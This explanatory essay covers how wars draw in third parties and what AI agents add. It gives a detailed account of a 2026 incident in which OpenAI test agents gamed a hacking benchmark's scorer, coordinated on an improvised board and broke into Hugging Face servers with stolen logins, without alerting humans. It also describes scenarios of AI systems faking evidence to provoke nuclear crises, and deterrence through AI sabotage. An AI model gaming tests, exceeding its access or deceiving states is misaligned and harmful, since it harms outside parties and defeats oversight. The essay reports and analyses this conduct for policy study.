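The effect of rivalry is the most relevant to agents with no shared history. If rivals are more likely to join each other's disputes, fewer wars might widen in a group without rivalries. But the study's list of rivalries was based on whom governments regarded as threatening enemies, not on how many disputes they had fought. States could count as rivals with little experience of confrontation, so the result shows that enmity attracts joiners but can't separate the effect of enmity from that of past confrontation.

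These figures cover only disputes that occurred. An attacker that expects a strong state to defend its target may never start a dispute, so the most effective potential joiners may not appear in the data, as in Gallop's example of successful deterrence. Ruggiero, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, tries to account for such expectations in a working paper on disputes from 1816 to 2014. He estimates that economic networks make potential joiners less willing to fight, which keeps wars smaller but also encourages more attacks. The number of states that join each war could therefore be a misleading measure of stability, because a world with smaller wars may have more of them. He also finds that states tend to join the stronger side, and that China is becoming less willing to fight over Taiwan because it is more likely to face American opposition and less likely to have Russian support.

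### Why measures taken before a war predict late joining poorly

Most research on why states join wars relies on prewar conditions, such as a state's strength, its distance from the fighting and its alliances. Liebel objects that a late joiner had the same strength, location and allies on the first day of the war, when it chose to stay out. Those conditions alone therefore can't explain why it joined later.

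Studies of joining typically record each state's characteristics once a year, but 58 of the 79 wars in one standard dataset lasted less than a year, so the figures rarely change during a war. Distances between capitals do not change at all. Joyce and colleagues also found that most of the features they measured predicted joining best at the beginning of a dispute and less well later.

Joining is also rare, which makes it hard to predict. In one older study that Liebel reviews, only 44 of 2,167 potential joiners entered a war within its first two months. A forecaster who always predicted that a state would stay out would have been right 98% of the time. Another study found that war spread in 2.5% of cases, rising to 6.4% for states that shared some kind of border and alliance with a belligerent, but about 94% of those states still stayed out. Many studies also exclude weak and distant states,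 so they can't explain why Brazil sent troops to Italy in 1944 or why Sardinia joined the Crimean War in 1855.

Liebel argues that the missing information comes from the fighting. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, China stayed out, although it was as powerful and as close to Korea as it would be in October. On 15 September, United Nations forces landed at Incheon, behind the North Korean army, and then drove north towards the Chinese border. China tried diplomacy and on 10 October publicly declared that it was willing to defend its territory. Its troops were in combat by 25 October. The People's Republic was barely a year old, so Washington had little past conduct by which to judge its warnings.

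By contrast, France and Russia stayed out of the war of 1866, in which Prussia defeated Austria, although they were strong, near the fighting and likely to lose from a Prussian victory. The war ended in less than seven weeks, which may have left them too little time to reconsider.

To test the idea, Liebel collected data on individual battles in the wars from 1823 to 1988, recording how the fighting moved and when allies entered or left. He counts a state as a joiner only if its forces first fight in a battle after the first day of the war. By this rule, Brazil joined the Second World War in 1944, two years after declaring war, and most of the other Latin American states that declared war never joined. He reports that pre-war measures and events during the war together explain late joining better than pre-war measures alone, including for weak states.

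The political scientist Zachary Shirkey had earlier found that states were more likely to intervene in the months after a surprising event, such as an unexpected defeat or a political upheaval. Liebel objects that the researcher has to judge afterwards how surprising each event was, and that an event may surprise one government more than another. Battles are easier to compare, but looking only at battles leaves out political events that might matter as much.

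Data on battles can help an observer predict whether an ongoing war will widen. They are much less useful to two states deciding whether to start a war, because the battles that might bring in a third state have not yet happened.

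## AI agents that join or trigger a conflict

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found one another on a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's network. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was not involved in the test, with hundreds joining within hours. States rarely join other states' wars, and historians can only partly reconstruct why some do, but most of these agents' written reasoning survives.

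These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and an outside researcher to work at OpenAI's offices for six days.

### Who joined, when and why

The main board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within a few hours, over 50 agents were posting. Over the next two days, they mostly looked for ways to trick the test's automated scorer. They already knew a shortcut to the right answers but believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained that way. Some thought data stored at Hugging Face might show how the scorer worked.

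On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins and shared them. Early on 11 July the same agent got data out of one of the company's servers, and another confirmed that the method worked. Participation among the agents on the board then rose rapidly from about 20%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. This share measures willingness to join better than the overall figure, in which 700 of the 1,200 agents joined, because many of the other 500 had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived after it had faded.

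METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had been told to hack | 25 |
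| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for this kind of analysis and did not have time to check the sorting in detail. The reasons an agent writes down may also differ from what caused its actions.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. METR describes one that refused to take part, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes others that walked away, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". No agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so.

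### Imitation or selection

The best-known evidence that the agents copied one another is a line from one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson takes this as a sign that misbehavior spread from agent to agent. But the agent also cited the impossibility of the task, and it was deciding whether to continue something it had already started. METR's list has no category for imitation. The closest categories are assignments from other agents and helping peers, and each applied to a quarter of the joiners or fewer.

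Nearly all the joiners expected the attack to be useful. The news that it worked could have persuaded each of them to join, even if none had known how many others were taking part. The late joiners in Liebel's account of interstate war similarly respond to events in the fighting.

Peers clearly swayed some decisions. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, recognized that it should not, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Peers could also restrain one another. An agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first dropped the idea. The vetoing agent used the same name as the one that had found the way into Hugging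 Face.

Anderson also raises the alternative that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, in which case it might have given them a justification for what they were doing anyway. This would also help explain why none of them reported the attack. In an earlier case that fits this reading, an agent in a training run in May couldn't continue without a missing file and used someone's exposed Hugging Face login to look for it, apparently without any prompting from peers.

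OpenAI's figures support part of this argument. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board.

However, circumstance mostly determined which agents were selected. The agents were copies of a few models, so those given impossible tasks did not start out more dishonest than those given solvable ones. Other copies would probably have looked for the board if given the same tasks. If so, an operator can't remove the danger by excluding a few bad agents.

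Selection also doesn't explain the jump in participation on 11 July, because the 533 agents were already on the board. Their willingness to cheat presumably did not change overnight, but they had new information. The case is therefore strong evidence that agents in the same position respond similarly to the same news, but only weak evidence that they join because others have joined.

An experiment could separate the effect of technical information from that of peer behavior by giving copies of a model the same information while varying how many peers they see using it. METR could not run this experiment on the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had locked the model away after the incident.

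The other 5% of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 10% of the agents on the board. If both figures are accurate, about 29% of the Sol agents attacked, compared with 62% of the internal model's agents. The gap could reflect a difference in character, but the Sol agents may also have had less time or been on the board on different days.

### A coalition without a past

The agents had no memory of earlier dealings with one another, yet they cooperated almost at once. Ten hours after the main board began, its founder gave its research notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more time left. The newcomer became a leading organizer and assigned work to others. Agents understood very terse messages from strangers. METR suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar problems.

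The size of the group mattered because the agents could share their findings on the board. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,200 agents had a 0.1% chance of finding a way into Hugging Face by itself. There would be a 70% chance that at least one succeeded, but on average only about one would get in. With the board, one success was enough for hundreds to get in.

States that could stop an aggressor often leave the job to others, and the temptation to do so grows with the number of states that could step in. METR did not notice agents free-riding on the group's work. Some risked their own tasks by running experiments that could end their runs, so that the other agents could learn from the results. Many of these agents were not acting entirely selflessly, because they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they were not supposed to have. One concluded that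 its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational.

Cooperation was also easier for the July agents because they wanted information, which each could share without losing it. They had nothing to divide, so they had little reason to fear betrayal. In the earlier example of two parties ganging up on a third, the winners had to divide what they took, and distrust between them could protect the victim.

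Agents that have never met can still share a history through their training. OpenAI trained the internal model to persist at tasks and to work with other agents. During part of that training, agents were leaving one another notes on an earlier message board, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this behavior. It wiped the earlier board on 6 July, before the test, but copies of the model built another within two days. No agent remembered the first board, but the model may have learned from it that other agents exist and are worth asking for help.

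Sharing an origin did not help the agents identify one another. On 13 July one of them admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered a response that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent accepted a signature without checking it.

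Hammond and colleagues would class the episode as collusion because outsiders bore the harm. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data and code. They also misused an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and an account at another company. Their reason was mistaken, since OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, and the attack did not improve their scores.

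It isn't known whether the coalition would have lasted. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and by then all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR thinks an outside process probably shut the agents down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### Catalytic war

The July agents took part in an attack, but a third party can also start a conflict between others without fighting in it. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) defines catalytic nuclear war as a third party deliberately causing a war between two nuclear-armed states or worsening a crisis between them.

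The idea of catalytic war dates from the Cold War. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, listed it among the ways a nuclear war might begin. As more countries acquired nuclear weapons, strategists worried that a small power might attack one superpower and make it blame the other. A weaker state could also create a crisis to force a stronger friend to help it. South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear bombs, planned to reveal them to Western governments in an emergency, hoping they would intervene.

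James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, extended the idea to AI. He argued that a third party could use new technology to provoke a nuclear confrontation, for example through cyberattacks or faked recordings. Panda observes that recent work of this kind mostly assumes that humans set the goal and use AI as a tool. Humans have already used AI this way at a lower level of conflict. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude agents for espionage.

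Panda proposes that the third party could be the AI system itself. He is concerned with "self-sovereign" AI, systems that can pay for their own computing and keep themselves running without human involvement. Panda suggests that such a system might benefit from causing a crisis between two nuclear powers if they were competing to regulate AI and their rules threatened the computers it ran on.

An AI agent would not need access to nuclear weapons to trigger a conflict. Panda imagines one paying a militia to start violence on a disputed border, or attacking one state's computers and leaving evidence against the other. In another of his scenarios, an agent poses as a human analyst with a strong record of work on one state's missiles. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that the state has moved warheads closer to the front, and the rival's intelligence service believes the report because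 the source has always been right. GPT-5.2 exploited trust in a similar way in one of Payne's games, but the rival in Panda's scenario would not know that the analyst was an opponent.

A record of hostility between the two states would make the deception easier. Suppose somebody plants evidence of a kind that is five times as likely to appear if state B is guilty as if it is innocent. If A had thought there was a 10% chance that B was behind the attack, it should now put the chance at 36%. If past disputes had led it to start from 50%, it should now put the chance at 83%. A third party would therefore find it harder to provoke a conflict between two states that barely know each other than between old enemies, though states that barely know each other may misread each other in other ways. Old enemies have the advantage of being more likely to know each other's usual methods and to have a direct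 line for asking questions.

### Which steps have happened

A catalytic war started by an AI system would require roughly the following steps.

| Step | Evidence from 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| An AI system acts beyond what its operator allows | Shown in the Hugging Face attack |
| It keeps running without its operator | Not shown, since the attackers depended on OpenAI's computers |
| It wants a crisis between two states, or causes one by accident | Not shown |
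| It reaches systems or people that matter to those states | Partly shown, with companies as the targets |
| A state blames the wrong party | Partly shown, in that the source stayed unknown for days |
| Leaders act on the mistake before anyone corrects it | Not shown |

The attack on Hugging Face is most informative about the fifth step. The agents got into its servers on 11 July, and the company announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the break-in. For comparison, the entire Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days.

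If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was behind the attack, OpenAI could have sincerely denied it and been wrong. A hotline between two governments has the same weakness if neither knows what agents within its territory are doing. The victim might also trace an attack to the right computers but draw the wrong conclusion. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI system. If a state found the name of a rival's leading AI company in its logs during a crisis, it might assume that the rival's government had ordered the attack. Panda makes a similar point about self-sovereign AI, which a frightened government might believe its adversary controls.

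OpenAI traced the attack to its agents because it had records of what they had done, and because the logins they had saved matched ones that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. If a system had no operator, nobody would have such records. However, the July agents made little effort to hide from people. METR found many attempts to fool automated checks but only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive humans, such as misleading descriptions attached to malicious files. It found no plan to frame anyone for the attack.

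The evidence of deliberate false attribution is the disguised code in Anthropic's coding experiment, which led to no reported retaliation against the wrong agent.

### Grounds for doubt

Human leaders still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that this decision should remain under human control. Human control stops an AI system from launching a weapon, but even complete human control does not rule out Panda's scenarios, which all work by misleading or alarming the people in charge. Still, leaders would have time to hesitate, seek other evidence and ask the other side, any of which could make the plot fail.

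States also have procedures for checking a warning. On 9 November 1979 American computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers compared the alarm with satellite and radar readings, which showed nothing, and no retaliation followed. Officers would check a false report of launched missiles the same way. A false report that warheads have moved to a forward base is harder to rule out, because satellites may detect little of the move. Panda acknowledges that his false-analyst scenario depends on the target not using equally capable AI to check the evidence.

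Motive is the hardest step to infer from the July attack. The agents had the narrow goal of a better test score, and Anderson notes that the group kept to it. He predicts that groups of rogue agents will tend to become more ambitious, because an agent with a large goal has more need to recruit others, but he considers the evidence from this incident mixed. Nothing in METR's account suggests that any agent cared about relations between states.

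The test was also unusual in that OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, given many of them impossible tasks, and switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. When it ran a similar test with the instructions and software from one of its products, it found that the tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about a self-sovereign system, which would have no company to maintain those safeguards.

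A catalytic war would also require deceiving people, which the July agents sometimes refused to do, as the vetoed email shows. But this restraint may not be general. Anderson describes another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test, but it pressured the human maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code.

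## Threats of sabotage between AI developers

An AI project could give states a reason to fight if one of them expected it to let its owner dominate the others. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, proposed using this danger as a deterrent. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate the others through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

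### How the deterrent would work

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, could build weapons that defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use it peacefully, so they would treat the project as a threat to their existence. The most likely route to superintelligence, in their view, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, which would threaten the developer's allies as well as its enemies.

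The threatened sabotage escalates in steps:

1. Spies find out what a rival's AI project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly degrade its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar ladder and adds the supply chain for AI chips to the possible targets.

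Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set conditions for keeping these threats of sabotage stable. States need to see into one another's data centres so that they don't miss a bid for dominance or wrongly suspect one. They should tell one another in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. The projects also have to stay vulnerable, so states should avoid hardening data centres against sabotage and should build them far from cities, where an attack would kill few people. Hendrycks and Khoja think the projects are easy to keep vulnerable for now, because leading data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and security at most AI companies is lax.

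The deterrence described in the first section threatens to punish an attacker, whereas sabotage makes the attacker's bid fail, which lowers its expected gain without necessarily adding a loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason why punishment might not be enough. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the attacker's loss from the attempt itself, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of disarming the victim. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 when π is 50% and more than 910 when π is 10%. In a race for AI, the loser cannot retaliate once the winner dominates, and if the winner loses control of its system, the loser suffers too. A state that fears this outcome has to stop its rival before the race ends.

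### A threat that nobody has tested

No government has publicly said which AI projects it would attack, and nobody has seen how a major power would respond to such an attack. The danger from these projects is also a forecast, whereas the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed governments what nuclear weapons could do.

In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible on its way and easy to trace. The victim's weapons would very probably survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides know this. AI, by contrast, advances gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond. Developers might hide or scatter their data centres, and sabotage might fail or be hard to trace.

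Comparing threats of sabotage between AI developers with nuclear deterrence means comparing a new proposal with a system that has had decades of practice. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, both sides relied on bombers that an enemy could destroy on the ground, and neither had satellites to count the other's forces. American missile submarines began their patrols in 1960, the year American spy satellites first returned photographs. The hotline followed in 1963, and treaties limiting missiles and missile defences in 1972. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came before the hotline and the treaties, so the two governments developed some of what now looks like a natural advantage of nuclear deterrence only after a near-disaster.

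A race for superintelligence might leave less time to learn than the Cold War did. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that a recursion could finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years. Even that is much shorter than the 23 years between the first Soviet nuclear test and the 1972 treaties.

Nuclear states learned to protect their weapons because vulnerable ones invite attack. MAIM also reverses this lesson, because it requires an AI project to remain easy to attack so that rivals can threaten to sabotage it.

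States have sabotaged weapons projects before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later wrecked Iranian centrifuges. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. None of these attacks led to nuclear war, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond. After the 1981 bombing, Iraq pursued a bomb in secret and on a larger scale, which is the reaction MAIM most needs to avoid.

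The closest thing the United States and China have to a record of confrontation over AI is their dispute over chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The summit still went ahead warmly. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was building its own supply. Each government has therefore seen how the other reacts to trade policy meant to slow its AI industry. The reaction so far has been protest and greater self-reliance, and self-reliance makes later threats to cut off chips less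 effective.

### What a third rival changes

Much of the debate treats the race as one between two states. Wildeford and Delaney assume an American leader and a Chinese challenger, though they acknowledge that the original proposal is about rival countries in general. The number of rivals matters a good deal, as the following example shows.

Suppose equally matched rivals compete for a prize worth 1, and disabling another's project uses resources worth 0.2. With two rivals, each has a 1/2 chance of winning. Disabling the other raises the attacker's chance to 1, an expected gain of 0.5, so the attack is worthwhile. With three rivals, each has a 1/3 chance, and disabling one raises the remaining two to 1/2. The attacker's expected gain is then only 1/6, or about 0.17, which is less than the 0.2 it uses, so the attack is not worthwhile. The third rival gains the same 0.17 without using any resources.

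A third rival therefore makes peace among equals more stable. But MAIM depends on states being willing to strike a rival that pulls ahead, and the bystander's gain weakens that threat too. Suppose one state starts a recursion that would give it a 90% chance of winning and leave the others to share 10%. If there is only one other state, it will strike, because that raises its chance from 0.1 to 1. If there are two, a strike by either raises both their chances from 0.05 to 0.5. Each would rather strike than let the recursion succeed, but would prefer that the other do it.

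By the same reasoning as in the earlier buck-passing example, each strikes with a probability of 56%, which leaves a 20% chance that nobody strikes. With three rivals, staying level is worth 1/3 to a state considering the recursion, while an unopposed recursion is worth 0.9. The threat therefore deters the state only if the chance of a strike is above 63%. The table repeats the calculation for larger groups.

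| Rivals | Attacker's gain from disabling an equal, minus the cost of 0.2 | Chance that somebody strikes the recursion | Chance needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.30 | 100% | 44% |
| 3 | −0.03 | 80% | 63% |
| 4 | −0.12 | 46% | 72% |
| 5 | −0.15 | 15% | 78% |

With these numbers, two rivals are tempted to attack each other even when neither has made a bid for dominance. Three rivals leave one another alone and still deter a bid. With four or more, the threat of attack is too weak to deter one. The number at which deterrence fails depends on the cost of a strike and the size of the lead, but each additional rival weakens the threat regardless, because it takes a share of what the attacker wins.

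These probabilities apply to states with no shared history and no convention about which of them acts. In groups of up to five, if every state expected a particular one to strike, the others could wait and the threat would be certain again. A past crisis can create such an expectation, as when allies get used to relying on the strongest among them. A group with no shared history would have to agree on who strikes, and few states would volunteer.

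Two of the three rivals could also split the cost of a strike on the third. Each would then lose 0.1 and gain 0.17, so a joint strike would be worthwhile even against an equal. But they would need to trust each other, because removing the third project would leave them in a two-way race, where a strike is worthwhile. If each were equally likely to strike first, their expected winnings would be 0.4 each instead of 0.5, and the gain from removing the third would fall to 0.07, less than each one's 0.1 share of the cost.

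Real rivals differ in what they could gain or lose from sabotage. Several leading AI companies are American, so a state that disabled one of them would mostly help the others. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Such a country would gain nothing if one rival won instead of another, and it would have no AI project of its own for anyone to sabotage in return.

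### Objections and replies

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments hold the beliefs MAIM requires. The trailing state must be confident that a rival's superintelligence would lead to its domination, and must prefer risking war to being dominated. The leader must recognise this and prefer slower development to war. But the trailing state may doubt that it would be dominated, because the United States and China seemed only months apart in early 2025, a state that fell behind might steal the leader's model, and well-protected nuclear forces might still deter an opponent with superintelligence. Governments also regard training an AI model as legitimate and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous.

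Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will spy on rivals' AI and military hackers will prepare to attack it, with little need for justification. They expect norms to follow, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. This is a better reply to doubts about whether states can sabotage rivals' AI than to doubts about whether rivals will believe the threat, because a secret plan deters a rival only if the rival knows of it and thinks the other side's leaders would use it.

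Diplomacy between the United States and China suggests that two rivals can come to share a fear about AI within two years, though this is a smaller step than agreeing that the fear would justify an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks in Switzerland in 2024 at which the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. By May 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed both governments enough for them to consider an emergency channel.

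The risk of nuclear war is a harder problem for the proposal. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might accept American dominance rather than take that risk. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American warning to argue that deterrence does not need precise limits, because no rival has tested how damaging a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response. But if that vague threat protects the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres, and so deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

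In the illustration above, even a small risk of nuclear war could deter a strike. A cost of 0.2 could represent a 2% chance of a war that does ten times as much harm as the prize is worth. If the chance were above 5%, a strike on an equal would not be worthwhile even with two rivals. Above 9%, neither of two rivals would strike even to stop a recursion that had a 90% chance of succeeding.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses little by defying the threat, because it ends up without a project whether it halts or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether. Tying the threat to a recursion would push developers towards less risky methods, and a state that hardened its project would have to divert money from research. The RAND objection is strong if halting means giving up AI, but weaker if it means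 giving up only a recursion, because the state then stays level with its rivals and keeps its share of the benefits.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a prisoner's dilemma to describe how supporters see the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. Two states each get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If sabotage had more than a 25% chance of stopping a lone racer and leaving it with 0, racing alone would be worth less than mutual restraint. The two states could still end up racing, because neither would want to be the only one that held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, to a race. But they warn that if states harden their projects against hackers, the threat of sabotage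 will rest on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

Wildeford and Delaney describe that alternative for the United States, which could protect its projects, conceal their progress and commit itself to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination on limits.

Defenders of MAIM reply that it does not depend on attribution, because a state deciding whether to start a recursion cares how likely sabotage is, not who would carry it out. This is right about the threat, but attribution also affects what happens after a strike. Suppose there are three rivals and the attacker's whole loss of 0.2 comes from the victim's retaliation. If the victim has to guess which of the other two attacked, the attacker's expected loss halves to 0.1, as in the nuclear example. That is less than its gain of 0.17, so striking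 an equal becomes worthwhile and the peace that the third rival brought disappears. The bystander also bears an expected loss of 0.1 for a strike it did not carry out.

Critics also say that MAIM has no clear limits. Because progress is gradual, a developer could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Defenders commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article named fully automated research by thousands of AI systems as a limit, and thought a recursion would take months and be visible to rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states can clarify vague limits by talking and, if that fails, use early acts of sabotage to signal that a developer has crossed a line. Covert sabotage, the second step of the ladder, seems badly suited to this, because an engineer whose training run produces a disappointing model may blame a bug, and a developer that doesn't notice the sabotage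 gets no warning.

Jason Ross Arnold's critique in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, focuses on how hard it is to see a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of war, but attribute these problems to the race itself and say MAIM's inspections would reduce them. That is a fair defence of the regime with inspections, but it does not apply to the minimal version, which they say needs no new treaty. Under that version, states would be acting on whatever their spies could find.

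The argument continued in late 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites both sides and warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. In November Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he urged researchers to depart from the "default path". Fear of losing control gives every state, including the developer's allies, a reason to stop a recursion, but states may still be tempted to leave the burden of stopping it to others.

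### A channel built before a crisis

The United States and China are trying to set up a hotline for AI before any major crisis, whereas Washington and Moscow set up theirs only after the Cuban missile crisis. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the line on 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's confirmation from a day later, which has nearly the same wording but refers to AI.

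The announcement left most details of the channel undefined, including its starting date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the two sides had not explained which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

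VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country would be likely to trigger its use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

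Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and would then need an agreed threshold and technical staff. The order matters because OpenAI's nine-day delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack would also have delayed any alert.

The channel would be more useful for accidents than for the sabotage that MAIM envisages. A government that learned of an escaped agent could report it before the other side mistook it for an attack. But if a government had secretly damaged a rival's training run, it would have every reason to deny it, and if the victim discovered a false denial made over the channel, later assurances would be less credible. Even honest alerts carry a risk, because they may reveal how capable a model is and where it runs. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive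 information.

The announced arrangement also connects only two governments. It would not have warned Australia, which reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A third state that sees an unexplained attack on its systems would still have to guess at the cause, and two states that have just exchanged explanations might believe each other and suspect the third.

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents and expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later. A Chinese summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option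 to contain chip row*).

Bessent then announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other forces, but VOA found no mention of it in written statements from the talks. Xi did publicly call for AI to remain under human control. In his remarks, Bessent gave no date for opening the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
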